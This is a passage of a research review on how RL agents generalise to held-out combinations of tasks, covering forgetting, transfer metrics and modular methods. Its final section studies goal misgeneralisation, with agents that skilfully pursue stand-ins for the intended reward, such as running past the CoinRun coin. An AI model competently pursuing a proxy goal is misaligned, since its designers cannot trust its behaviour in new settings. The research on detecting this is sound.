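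A model's score on new combinations may largely reflect how good it is at the task in general, which could also explain the agreement that does exist between tests. Five of the ten pairs of tests with the highest agreement include an ordinary random split, when four would be expected if random splits agreed with other tests as often as compositional splits do. An experimenter should therefore report the model's accuracy on familiar combinations alongside its score on new ones.

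Fu and Liu (2026) and Willkomm and colleagues (2026) also show how much a model's score can depend on the test, even within a single dataset. All of this evidence comes from language tasks, and tests of agents might agree more or less than language tests do.

The disagreement is a good reason to avoid ranking agents by a single "compositional ability", but the tests can be useful without measuring one. To find out whether an arm can put plates on shelves without practising that task, researchers can leave that combination out of training and then test the arm on it. The result doesn't depend on how the same network would rank on SCAN. Researchers can also compare two training methods fairly on the same held-out tasks, as long as they draw conclusions only about those tasks or similar ones.

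Held-out combinations also expose failures that ordinary tests miss. Hussing and colleagues trained a plain network on 56 tasks, only one of which used the IIWA arm. The network succeeded in 95% of attempts at those tasks, but in only 2% of attempts at the other 63 IIWA tasks. More episodes of the training tasks, with the objects in new positions, would not have revealed this failure.

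## What changes when environments are learned one after another?

An agent that learns the door rooms one after another may fail in switch/ice because it has forgotten how to brake. The test then doesn't show whether the agent can combine braking with pressing a switch.

Forgetting can be severe. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned four parking tasks in turn using PPO or SAC, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. When training moved from perpendicular to diagonal parking, the PPO agents lost much of their ability to park perpendicularly. SAC stores past experience and keeps training on samples from it, and the SAC agents kept their earlier skills as long as the store held enough experience from the earlier tasks. Two agents could therefore get different scores in switch/ice just because one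 had kept more of its experience on ice.

### Forgotten, or never combined?

The retest for forgetting should cover both neighbouring rooms and come immediately before the held-out test. Scores from the end of each training block are no substitute, because later blocks may have changed the agent. Suppose the success rates are:

| Room | Sequential training, end of the room's own block | Sequential training, just before the test | Joint training |
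|---|---|---|---|
| Key/dry | 96% | 85% | 96% |
| Key/ice | 90% | 35% | 90% |
| Switch/dry | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Switch/ice | no training | 20% | 60% |

The sequential agent's success in key/ice has fallen from 90% to 35%, so forgetting probably explains at least part of its poor score in switch/ice. Forgetting would be a less likely explanation if the key/ice score were still 90%. If the joint agent had the same number of episodes in each room, its 60% shows that the three rooms provide enough information for a much higher score.

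*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes lasting forgetting from a *stability gap*, a sharp but temporary drop in performance on earlier tasks when the task changes. Retesting just after the change to switch/dry could therefore make a temporary drop look like lasting forgetting.

Varying the order of the rooms provides further evidence. Three rooms can come in six orders, and key/ice is last in two of them. If the agent brakes in front of the switch only when it has practised on ice recently, forgetting is the likely cause of its failures in the other orders. The order can also affect which goal an agent pursues, not just what it is able to do.

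Experimenters should also state whether they froze the agent's weights during the test. If learning continues, the score partly measures adaptation, and an agent that has forgotten how to brake may quickly relearn it. The retest in key/ice would also give the agent extra practice on ice just before the held-out test.

### Remembering everything may not be enough

An agent that scores well in key/ice can still stop in front of a key, but it may not have learned to brake in a way that would also work in front of a switch. Training on one room at a time may make the agent less likely to learn this, even if it forgets nothing.

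Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on image networks in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*. In their simplest experiment, a network first learned to tell odd from even digits in clean images, then small digits (0 to 4) from large ones in noisy images. It was then tested on telling odd from even digits in noisy images, a combination held out of training.

To remove forgetting, Hess and colleagues stored a copy of the network after each stage and trained a simple classifier on the features of both copies. This worked better than using only the final network, so forgetting caused some of the damage. But a network that trained on both kinds of data together in the second stage did better still. They call this further benefit the *co-observation effect*. Their explanation is that a network training only on small and large digits learns to handle noise in a way that suits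 that task. Storing a copy preserves what the network learned but doesn't make it more general.

The two training tasks shared neither the question nor the type of image, like the two opposite door rooms, so the effect may be smaller when training environments overlap. But Hess and colleagues also found the effect when they split ordinary image collections into four random parts, which made every stage alike. Replaying about 15% of the earlier images made a single network perform as well as the stored copies, and replaying about 30% closed half the remaining gap to joint training. Replay therefore seems both to prevent forgetting and to let the network compare old and new data while it learns.

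*Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) found a similar limit in logic puzzles. Each puzzle was a shuffled list of statements that defined one variable in terms of another, and the network had to work out every variable's value. Each training stage used a different pair of values, but all the pairs shared one value. The test puzzles mixed values from different stages.

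Without replay of old examples, a small transformer called ALBERT got about 35% of the test answers right, slightly better than chance. It got nearly 60% with replay and 85% when trained on the full range of puzzles. In a simpler version of the experiment, replaying just 1% of the old examples had almost eliminated forgetting, so remembering each stage separately was evidently not enough for the model to connect them.

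Redman and colleagues then changed the later stages so that their puzzles mixed old and new values. ALBERT did about as well as after full training, but BERT, a similar network that does not reuse the same weights in every layer, did not. BERT had learned a shortcut in the first stage and kept it. Because the last stage contained the full range of puzzles, this result shows the lasting effects of early training but doesn't test untrained combinations.

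### Measuring transfer

Three measures describe how learning in one environment affects performance in another. Let dᵢ be the i-th environment, or collection of tasks, in the training sequence, and let S be the agent's success rate.

*Backward transfer* is the change in success on an earlier environment caused by later training:

B(k, i) = S_end(dᵢ; k) − S_end(dᵢ; i)

The first term is success on dᵢ after training on environment k, and the second is success on dᵢ at the end of its own block. In the invented results above, backward transfer to key/ice is 0.35 − 0.90 = −0.55. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means later training improved an old skill.

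*Forward transfer* is the effect of earlier training on a new environment. Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024), in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by comparing the agent with one that starts from scratch:

FT = (A − A_scratch) / (1 − A_scratch)

A is the average success rate throughout training in the new environment, so fast learning raises it. If the experienced agent averages 0.7 and the beginner 0.4, forward transfer is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. Measuring forward transfer requires training in the new environment, so it is a score for an adaptation test.

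The *transfer gap* requires no beginner for comparison:

Δᵢ = S_start(dᵢ) − S_end(dᵢ₋₁)

This gap is the agent's success at the start of a new environment minus its success at the end of the previous one. Like the generalisation gap, it can be near zero for an agent that performs badly. An agent that finishes one environment at 0.20 and starts the next at 0.20 has a gap of zero, while one that finishes at 0.95 and starts the next at 0.80 has a gap of −0.15, although it is far better in both environments. The gap also depends on difficulty, since an easier second environment can hide a failure to transfer.

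### Banyan: one change of tasks

In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) used every comparison except the scratch comparison. They ran their experiments in Banyan, a simulated world for studying long training sequences. The agent moves around a six-by-six grid and has to produce a goal object. It can transform some objects directly and merge others by placing them next to each other. The recipe for a goal object may require several of these operations in the right order. The agent sees the grid and the goal object but not the recipe, and a wrong merge can end the episode with a penalty.

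Every task has three factors, which the experimenters can vary separately:

- the *layout*, which is the arrangement of walls and starting positions;
- the *task-tree topology*, which is the shape of the recipe, including which steps depend on which;
- the *object assignment*, which determines which objects fill the places in that shape.

A new layout is another example of a kind the agent has already seen, whereas a new topology is closer to a held-out combination because it puts familiar operations in a new order.

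Seth and colleagues trained agents on one collection of tasks, then on a second with new layouts, object assignments or topologies. They varied the number of tasks in the first collection but always trained the agents for 100 million steps on each collection.

| Factor varied | Number in the first collection | Transfer gap as the number rose | Backward transfer to the first collection |
|---|---|---|---|
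| Layouts | 1 to 10,000 | approached zero | no visible change |
| Object assignments | 1 to 10,000 | approached zero | no visible change |
| Topologies | 1 to 256 | approached zero | improved markedly |

The pattern was the same for PPO and for PQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and usually picks the highest. PQN's estimates were also more accurate at the start of the second collection when the first collection had been more diverse.

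According to Seth and colleagues, the result for topologies is different because each topology needs its own order of steps. An agent that trains on many topologies therefore has to learn something more general, whereas it can reuse the same order when only the walls or objects change.

In a second world, PointMass, the agent moves a point around a flat surface and brings objects to a station that merges them. Raising the number of object assignments from 1 to 1,000 improved the transfer gap from about −0.95 to about −0.5, and backward transfer from about −0.8 to about zero. Even with 1,000 assignments, success still fell by about 50 percentage points when the tasks changed.

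### Banyan: nine changes in a row

The next experiment used ten collections in a row, each with *n* layouts and *n* topologies. At the highest setting, *n* = 256, each collection had 65,536 layout-topology combinations. The agents trained with PPO for 100 million steps on each collection and kept their weights from one collection to the next.

As before, more diversity brought the transfer gap close to zero at every change. But beyond a moderate level, it also lowered the success the agents finally reached:

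| Layouts and topologies per collection | Success at the end of the tenth collection |
|---|---|
| 16 of each | 0.94 |
| 32 of each | 0.89 |
| 64 of each | 0.87 |
| 128 of each | 0.83 |
| 256 of each | 0.81 |

With 16 of each, the agents' success was only 0.69 at the end of the first collection, so they learned later collections much better than the first. With 256 of each, success was already 0.79 at the end of the third collection and rose only to 0.81 by the tenth. The gaps at this setting were small because the agents began each new collection at roughly 0.8 and then hardly improved.

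These averages include some very easy tasks. In about one in six episodes, the goal object is already in the room and the agent only has to pick it up. An agent that could do only this would score about 0.17 on every collection and have a transfer gap of zero.

The agents continued to learn at the highest diversity. Their success on the first collection rose from 0.77 at the end of its own block to 0.93 after all ten blocks, even though they never trained on it again. By the end, they were better at tasks they had last practised 900 million steps earlier than at the ones they had just practised.

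Lack of practice may not explain the plateau. With 256 topologies, each gets only a sixteenth of the episodes it would get with 16, but the agents practiced no more on the first collection than on the tenth, and they eventually reached 0.93 on the first. If the two collections were equally hard and the agents had learned the details of both equally well, they should have scored about as high on the tenth.

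Those details include the recipes themselves. Seth and colleagues never used the same pair of inputs in two collections' recipes, although single objects could recur. Earlier training could teach the agent how to work towards a goal object in general, but the agent still had to find out which objects merge. In the door test, by contrast, the agent has already met the switch and the ice. Banyan's plateau is therefore evidence about learning new details after long and varied training, and it doesn't show that agents can't recombine familiar components.

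Seth and colleagues conclude that the agents kept refining what all the collections had in common but stopped specialising in new ones. They suspect a *primacy bias*, in which the features a network learns first limit what it learns later, and leave testing this to future work.

They tried several remedies:

| Remedy | How it works | Result at the highest diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Continual backprop | replaces the least useful units in the network with fresh ones | plateau remained; success on the first collection still rose |
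| Replay | adds 20% more training on an earlier collection after each new one | same |
| Separate output layers | gives each collection its own final layer | plateau remained; success on the first collection no longer rose |
| Transformer memory | replaces the recurrent network | same pattern as the original agent |
| Different network sizes | widens or narrows the main layers | highest diversity still produced the least learning |

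Replay mainly prevents forgetting, and these agents were not forgetting, so its failure is not surprising. Separate output layers hurt performance in one respect, because the agent had to start each collection with an untrained layer, and its success fell to about 0.1 each time before recovering.

Seth and colleagues found the same pattern in Kinetix, a physics simulation in which the agent controls motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Success was lower overall, but agents trained on 256 random tasks per collection kept improving, while those trained on 65,536 reached a plateau. Backward transfer to the first collection was strongly negative with 256 tasks and positive with 65,536. Kinetix tasks have no recipes, so the pattern doesn't depend on Banyan's task trees.

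Most of the long experiments used only three training runs per setting. Seth and colleagues also point out that they varied one part of the agent at a time, so a combination of remedies might still work. All three worlds are far from real applications, and much larger networks might behave differently.

### Learning the parts before the whole

Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, designed training sequences that each end with one chosen combination. A simulated robot arm learns some basic tasks in turn, then a task that combines them. Three of the six sequences are:

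| What the last task recombines | Earlier tasks, in order | Last task |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | pick up a cube; place a cube | pick up and place a cube |
| Appearance | move a cube from the red bin to the blue; yellow to blue; red to purple | yellow to purple |
| Both | pick up and place a cube; open a drawer | open the drawer and put the cube inside |

The second sequence has the same layout as the door rooms, with the starting bin and the target bin as the two factors. But the robot trains on the last task, whereas an agent in a zero-shot test would not train on switch/ice. Zhou and colleagues measure how fast the robot learns that task compared with a robot that starts from scratch. They give the robot a new policy for every task and carry over only the part of its world model that encodes camera images and predicts what actions will do. The benchmark therefore tests whether the robot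 can reuse its predictions, and gives little evidence of whether it can recombine policies.

They compared two existing world models. DreamerV3 learns partly by reconstructing the camera images, whereas TD-MPC2 learns only what helps it predict and control the current task. The table averages four training methods. Forgetting is the performance lost on earlier tasks, with returns scaled so that 0 is failure and 100 is a scripted expert. (Zhou and colleagues call this measure backward transfer, but with the opposite sign to Banyan's, so a lower value is better.)

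| Model and measure | Actions | Appearance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, forgetting | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| DreamerV3, forward transfer | 22 | 25 | 16 |
| TD-MPC2, forgetting | 32 | 58 | 69 |
| TD-MPC2, forward transfer | 17 | −2 | 2 |

Both models forgot most when actions and appearance changed together. TD-MPC2 also gained almost nothing from its earlier training whenever appearance changed. Zhou and colleagues think this is because a change in appearance affects the model's image encoder, and the errors then spread to its predictions.

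Replaying 5% of earlier experience gave the best forward transfer but only roughly halved forgetting compared with no protection. PackNet, which freezes part of the network after each task, almost eliminated forgetting, but the robot learned the last task more slowly than with replay. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reduced forgetting, but the robot then learned the combination more slowly than an untrained one. A method can therefore help a robot pass a retest on its earlier tasks while making it slower to learn to combine them.

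### Learning without changing the weights

Agents built on large language models can learn from a sequence of tasks while their weights stay fixed. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents household tasks in a simulation. At each step the agent saw an image and chose an action from a list. A basic task, such as putting a cup on a table, combined two simple operations. The advanced tasks in the main experiment combined four, drawn from two to four categories of basic task.

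Huang and colleagues tested two language models, each in four *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. The agents attempted the advanced tasks with no practice, with full records of two related basic tasks they had just attempted, or with only their own summaries of what they had learned. They completed 3% to 12% of the advanced tasks without practice, 16% to 52% with full records, and 22% to 38% with summaries.

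The benefit persisted in longer tasks. On tasks with six operations, one combination of model and harness succeeded 4% of the time without practice, 32% with full records and 26% with summaries.

These gains are weaker evidence of recombination than they appear. When Huang and colleagues varied the number of practice tasks from zero to six, most of the improvement came from the first one. A single basic task can teach the agent how the simulation works, for example that it has to walk to an object before picking it up, but it can't teach all the operations that an advanced task draws from several categories. Consistent with this, experience made the agents choose far fewer actions that were impossible at that moment. Testing agents after practice on an unrelated basic task would show how much of the gain comes from learning the simulation's general rules.

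In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) stored what an agent learned in a library of symbols instead of in network weights. A language model proposed concepts and operations, such as "acquire a key, then proceed", and a planning program used them to reach goals. The agent kept a new concept or operation only if it made enough further goals achievable to justify adding it. After training, the researchers froze the library and tested it in two families of grid worlds, BabyAI and Zelda.

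| Agent | BabyAI, earlier environments | BabyAI, held-out environments | Zelda, earlier environments | Zelda, held-out environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective library | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Library that keeps every reliable element | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| PPO | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Each figure is a success rate, including those that Dai and colleagues call backward transfer. The agent in the second row used the same proposals and reliability checks as the agent in the first, but kept all the knowledge found to be reliable. It did much worse even in environments where it had trained, so keeping more knowledge can make an agent less able to use what it knows.

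Because the library is frozen, one failure is easy to trace. In one held-out BabyAI environment, the agent had to put one object next to another and do the same with a second pair, and every method succeeded less than 15% of the time. None of the goals that the language model proposed in training involved a relation between two objects. The selective agent therefore had no reason to keep the concept "next to", so its failure doesn't show that it was unable to recombine what it had learned. Dai and colleagues regard their results, from three training runs per method, as preliminary.

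### Keeping components reusable

Modular methods try to prevent forgetting by storing different pieces of knowledge in separate parts of the agent. Mendez and Eaton's survey *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022) gives three reasons to expect this to work. An agent can solve a new task by connecting old modules in a new way. Training on that task changes only the modules it uses, so the knowledge in the others is preserved. And a small number of modules can serve a very large number of tasks, which limits the memory the agent needs.

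It is hard to learn the right modules from one task at a time. An agent that trains on all the door rooms together can compare them and find what key/ice and key/dry have in common. In sequential training, it has to form an "ice" module before it has seen a switch. Mendez and Eaton note that learning reusable modules from a single task is not possible in general, because the agent has limited data and can't know what later tasks will need. The modular agent in CompoSuite avoided part of this problem because its designers had already decided which module would handle each component.

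Malagón and colleagues use a simpler agent, CompoNet, which adds one policy module for each new task and freezes it afterwards. The new module computes a weighted mixture of the actions that all the earlier modules output, then adds its own correction. The agent can therefore copy an old policy that already solves the task, or use the correction to override the mixture if no old policy helps.

CompoNet was tested on 20 robot tasks and on different versions of two Atari games. The table compares its forward transfer with that of a single network that continued training on each new task.

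| Task sequence | CompoNet | Continued training |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks (Meta-World) | 0.01 | −0.21 |
| Space Invaders | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Freeway | 0.80 | 0.64 |

CompoNet forgets nothing. It also learned new versions of Freeway faster, but its advantage in Space Invaders was negligible. In the robot tasks, earlier training harmed the ordinary network but not CompoNet, which still learned no faster than an agent starting from scratch.

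CompoNet's modules also correspond to whole tasks. In the door rooms, one module would contain everything the agent learned in key/ice, including its tendency to go to the key. Freezing that module preserves what the agent learned about braking but doesn't separate it from that tendency. The agent might learn to mix this module with the one from switch/dry, but it would need practice in switch/ice to find the right mixture.

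Zhou and colleagues tested a modular world model that adds three small networks, called *experts*, for each task and freezes the old ones. A *router* learns how much weight to give each expert. Forgetting averaged 3.85, compared with 34.97 for TD-MPC2 with continued training and the same image encoder. Forward transfer was 36.18 for the modular model and 38.11 for TD-MPC2, so the modules reduced forgetting but did not make the new combination easier to learn than it was for TD-MPC2.

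Even that result depended on an image encoder that Zhou and colleagues had trained in advance on demonstrations of every task, including the final combinations, and then frozen. Without this encoder, the modular model was no better than TD-MPC2. Frozen experts are of little use if the encoder that supplies their input keeps changing. *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* (2026) likewise attributes forgetting in its experiments mainly to changes in the shared image features, and prevents those changes by freezing the network that produces the features.

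The modular model reused its old experts. When Zhou and colleagues switched off the new experts as the model moved a cube from the yellow bin to the purple one, it kept nearly all its performance, but it did poorly with only the new experts. However, the router used one fixed mixture of experts for a whole task. This suits a change of bins better than a task such as opening a drawer and then filling it, where the robot needs different skills at different moments. Zhou and colleagues suggest letting the mixture change during the task and adding capacity for the transitions between skills.

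*Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning* (Njupoun, Richards and colleagues, 2026) describes image networks with adjustable gates that strengthen or suppress modules, so the mixture can change for each new task. To handle an unseen combination of tasks, the network adjusts its gates using a few examples. A zero-shot test would not allow this light adaptation.

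Meinert and colleagues warn that an agent with a separate model for every task can appear stable while its need for memory or computation keeps growing. CompoNet adds a new module for each task, though its total size grows only in proportion to the number of tasks. It also needs a signal when the task changes and a label identifying the current task.

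## Can an agent act competently and still pursue the wrong goal?

Suppose two agents score zero in switch/ice. The first slides past the switch, hits the wall and gets stuck. The second brakes smoothly in the far corner, where the key lay in every icy training room, and waits there although the corner is empty. The second agent has kept what it learned about moving on ice, but uses it to reach the wrong place.

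Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the first kind of failure a *capability generalisation failure* and the second *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent with the second kind earns little reward in a new environment because it competently pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, and doesn't imply that the agent represents a goal internally or wants anything.

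The same agent can fail by acting incompetently or by competently pursuing the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, which a partner always demonstrated during training. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully and was penalised repeatedly. Its competence made the result worse, since standing still would have scored about zero.

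Shah and colleagues also use a stricter definition, under which a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is capable of the intended task in the new environment, meaning it could learn the task there much faster than a beginner. The failure of the agent in the corner would count if the agent learned to press the switch after a little practice in switch/ice.

### The coin at the end of the level

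The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

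Each place in a level either has a coin or doesn't, and either is the end or isn't:

| | Coin | No coin |
|---|---|---|
| **End of the level** | training | test |
| **Elsewhere** | test | training |

As with the two opposite door rooms, the 10 points for reaching the coin could be due entirely to the coin or entirely to the end of the level, because the two never varied independently in training. Having 100,000 levels didn't help, because they differed in other ways but all had the coin at the end.

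The failure can be hard to see from the raw score. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment, and its agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But a policy that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

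### How much variety is enough?

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents went for the coin far more reliably in the test, and randomizing its position in more levels helped further.

Other environments need more. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the wrong goal does badly on the right one. They varied the share of such levels in three maze games:

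| Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed in training |
|---|---|---|
| cheese in the top left corner | cheese elsewhere | about 10% |
| cheese and a dish in the same place | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| 3 keys and 10 chests to open | 10 keys and 3 chests | about 10% |

In the last game only opening chests earned a reward, but misgeneralising agents went on collecting keys they didn't need.

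Rare exceptions have little effect because failing on them barely lowers the agent's reward. If one level in 100 distinguishes the right goal from the wrong one, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1% of the maximum reward, and training often ends with a larger shortfall than that. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried training on the levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. They prove that an agent trained almost perfectly in this way can't misgeneralise badly on any level the selector has access to. In practice, the method usually worked with a smaller share of distinguishing levels than random sampling needed. But in the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than random sampling because it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past results.

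A selector can't choose a held-out combination, because training excludes it by design and the selector can neither find nor create it. Adding switch/ice to training would teach the agent to press the switch there, but switch/ice would then no longer be a held-out test. On a larger grid, the experimenter can train the agent on another combination where the far corner is useless, such as keypad/ice, and still hold out switch/ice.

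### What decides between goals that fit equally well?

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the general problem formally. It defines training as *ambiguous* between two goals if the same policies are best for both in every training environment. If the goals require very different behaviour in other environments, and the training method could produce any agent that is perfect in training, then it could produce one that pursues the wrong goal in those other environments. This follows almost directly from the definitions. It doesn't establish how often this will happen in practice, where training methods favour some goals over others.

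Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the line blocked its way to the gem. That looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a narrower explanation after training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. The agents received each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. Many agents seem to have learned to detect the yellow line mainly through one of those two channels. Most agents chose the yellow gem over a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line and others the gem, even though their training differed only in the random seed. An apparent preference for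 shape could therefore come from which channel an agent happened to use. This explanation is incomplete, because a measure of each agent's preferred channel explained only 56% of the variation in its choices between the gem and the red line.

### Training on one goal, then another

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue. The agents learned to reach an object in randomly generated eight-by-eight mazes. The object was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible goals. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step.

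The researchers trained twelve agents on one goal each. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which was one of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108 in the main analysis. They left out blue second goals as redundant because blue and red each occupy one colour channel. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps.

Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. One extra colour and two extra shapes brought the total to 24 objects, or 276 pairs, and the researchers tested each pair in 100 episodes.

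Few of these pairs are held-out combinations in the strict sense. For an agent trained on a red cross and then a black diamond, the new combinations are the red diamond and the black cross. Only 6 of the 276 pairs consist entirely of colours and shapes from its two goals. Each of the others includes a colour or shape that was in neither goal, so the study's overall figures mostly reflect how agents respond to partly unfamiliar objects.

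Brown and Young first checked whether each agent's choices were consistent enough to summarise with one score per object. In their model, the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. They calculated the scores from three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. On average, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This average covers 298 agents, including 190 that trained with distracting objects in some or all stages.

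The 89.7% shows that the choices were fairly consistent, but not that training history predicts them, because the scores came from the same agent's other choices.

### Old goals persist

On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of the result with the yellow line. But the agent trained on a red diamond, for example, mostly pursued red things, while the one trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses. Black had the least influence, probably because the maze walls were black too.

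Agents also stayed attracted to the features of earlier goals after later training, even though they may forget some of the skill needed to reach those goals. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds far more than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

When the two goals shared a feature, the first affected what the agent learned from the second. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent was strongly attracted to red but much less attracted to crosses than if it had trained on the red cross alone. An agent that already heads for red things can reach a red cross without learning anything about crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal conditioning *blocking*.

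The order of the goals matters. Crosses often attracted an agent less if they came second, but Brown and Young found no strong order effects when the goals had no feature in common.

### Predicting choices from training history

To predict these effects, Brown and Young developed *latent policy gradients*. The method replaces the agent's 4.8 million network parameters with ten hidden numbers and simulates how training changes them. In the simplest version, each number is the value of one colour or shape, and an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values. Training on an object raises both values until their sum reaches a target.

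Suppose the target is 2, all values start at zero, and colour and shape share each increase equally. Training on a red diamond gives red 1 and diamond 1. A red cross is then already worth 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross:

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
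| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This small example reproduces the main findings. Diamond keeps its value in the second row, red grows stronger, and cross ends up at half its value in the first row. Reversing the order swaps the values of diamond and cross. In the last row the goals share nothing, so the order wouldn't matter.

The values then determine the choices. For objects worth *a* and *b*, the predicted probability of reaching the first is

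eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + 1)

where the 1 represents reaching neither. The agent in the second row would value a red ring at 1.5 and a blue cross at 0.5. It would reach the ring first in 63% of episodes, the cross in 23% and neither in 14%. The agent trained only on a red cross would reach each equally often.

The full method also lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature change the value of another. It fits 57 settings, shared by all the agents, to the data. The fitted learning rates are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds, which explains why agents learned mainly about shape from the red cross and mainly about colour from the red diamond.

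Brown and Young compared the method with simpler versions. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones for agents held out of the fitting. The last column gives the share of pairs for which each version, when fitted to all the agents, correctly predicted which object was more popular.

| Version | Loss | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 87.7% |
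| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 87.1% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 77.3% |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | none |

Knowing the earlier goal clearly improves the predictions, but knowing the order adds little on average. Even so, when fitted only to agents with one goal, the method predicted the choices of agents with two goals better than any simpler version did.

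The 87.7% falls to 79.0% if the comparison ignores episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Dropping those episodes can't change which object is more popular, so the difference must come from which pairs count as near-ties. The 79.0% is probably the fairer comparison with the 89.7%.

The best sums of feature values also fit less well than a separate value for every object and agent, with a loss of 0.125 compared with 0.092. The separate features therefore don't seem to fully explain the agents' attraction to particular combinations.

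All the agents used the same kind of network and learning algorithm, and each training history was run with only one random seed. The averages over many histories are fairly reliable, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's findings suggest that a single agent, such as the one trained on the red diamond, might behave differently if retrained.

### When is a choice a mistake?

In CoinRun, the designers' rule awards points for a coin wherever it lies, so it also covers the test levels. An agent that runs past the coin makes a mistake, even though it couldn't have learned this from training. In the coloured mazes, an agent trained on a red cross may have to choose between a red ring and a blue cross, and the rule rewards neither. Its choice shows whether it follows colour or shape, but can't be right or wrong unless the designers intended something that the reward left out.

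Even an agent that makes a real mistake may not have a wrong goal. The agent waiting in the corner of switch/ice may be pursuing the right goal with a false belief about where the key is. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an observer often can't work out such beliefs from past behaviour. They assume that the agent knows exactly what each of its actions does in training and always picks the one it expects to be best. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, then meets patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data but lead to opposite treatments, so an observer can't tell from the data which one the system will choose.

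They also derive a formula for when an observer can rule out at least one action. The formula depends partly on how common the new condition was in training. If the condition never occurred, as with a held-out combination, the observer can't use the formula to rule out any action.

### Choosing combinations that separate goals

A useful test combination is one where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. The experimenter can list the goals that fit the training data and write down what each predicts. For CoinRun, the predictions are:

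| Test level | "Get the coin" | "Reach the end wall" | "Keep moving right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | goes to the end | goes to the end | goes to the end |
| Coin elsewhere | goes to the coin | stays at the wall | stays at the wall |
| Coin elsewhere, wall the agent can pass through | goes to the coin | stays at the wall | goes through the wall |

Moving the coin rules out the coin as the agent's goal, but it can't show whether the agent is trying to move right or reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with a wall the agent could pass through. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "keep moving right". Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

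Offering an agent a red ring and a blue cross can test whether it pursues red things or crosses. An agent that pursues only red crosses should go to neither, but so might one that can't find its way in a maze with two objects. Adding a trial with a red cross and an unrelated object would distinguish these two agents. The experimenter should also vary the other features, because an agent that picks the red ring over the blue cross may be avoiding blue.

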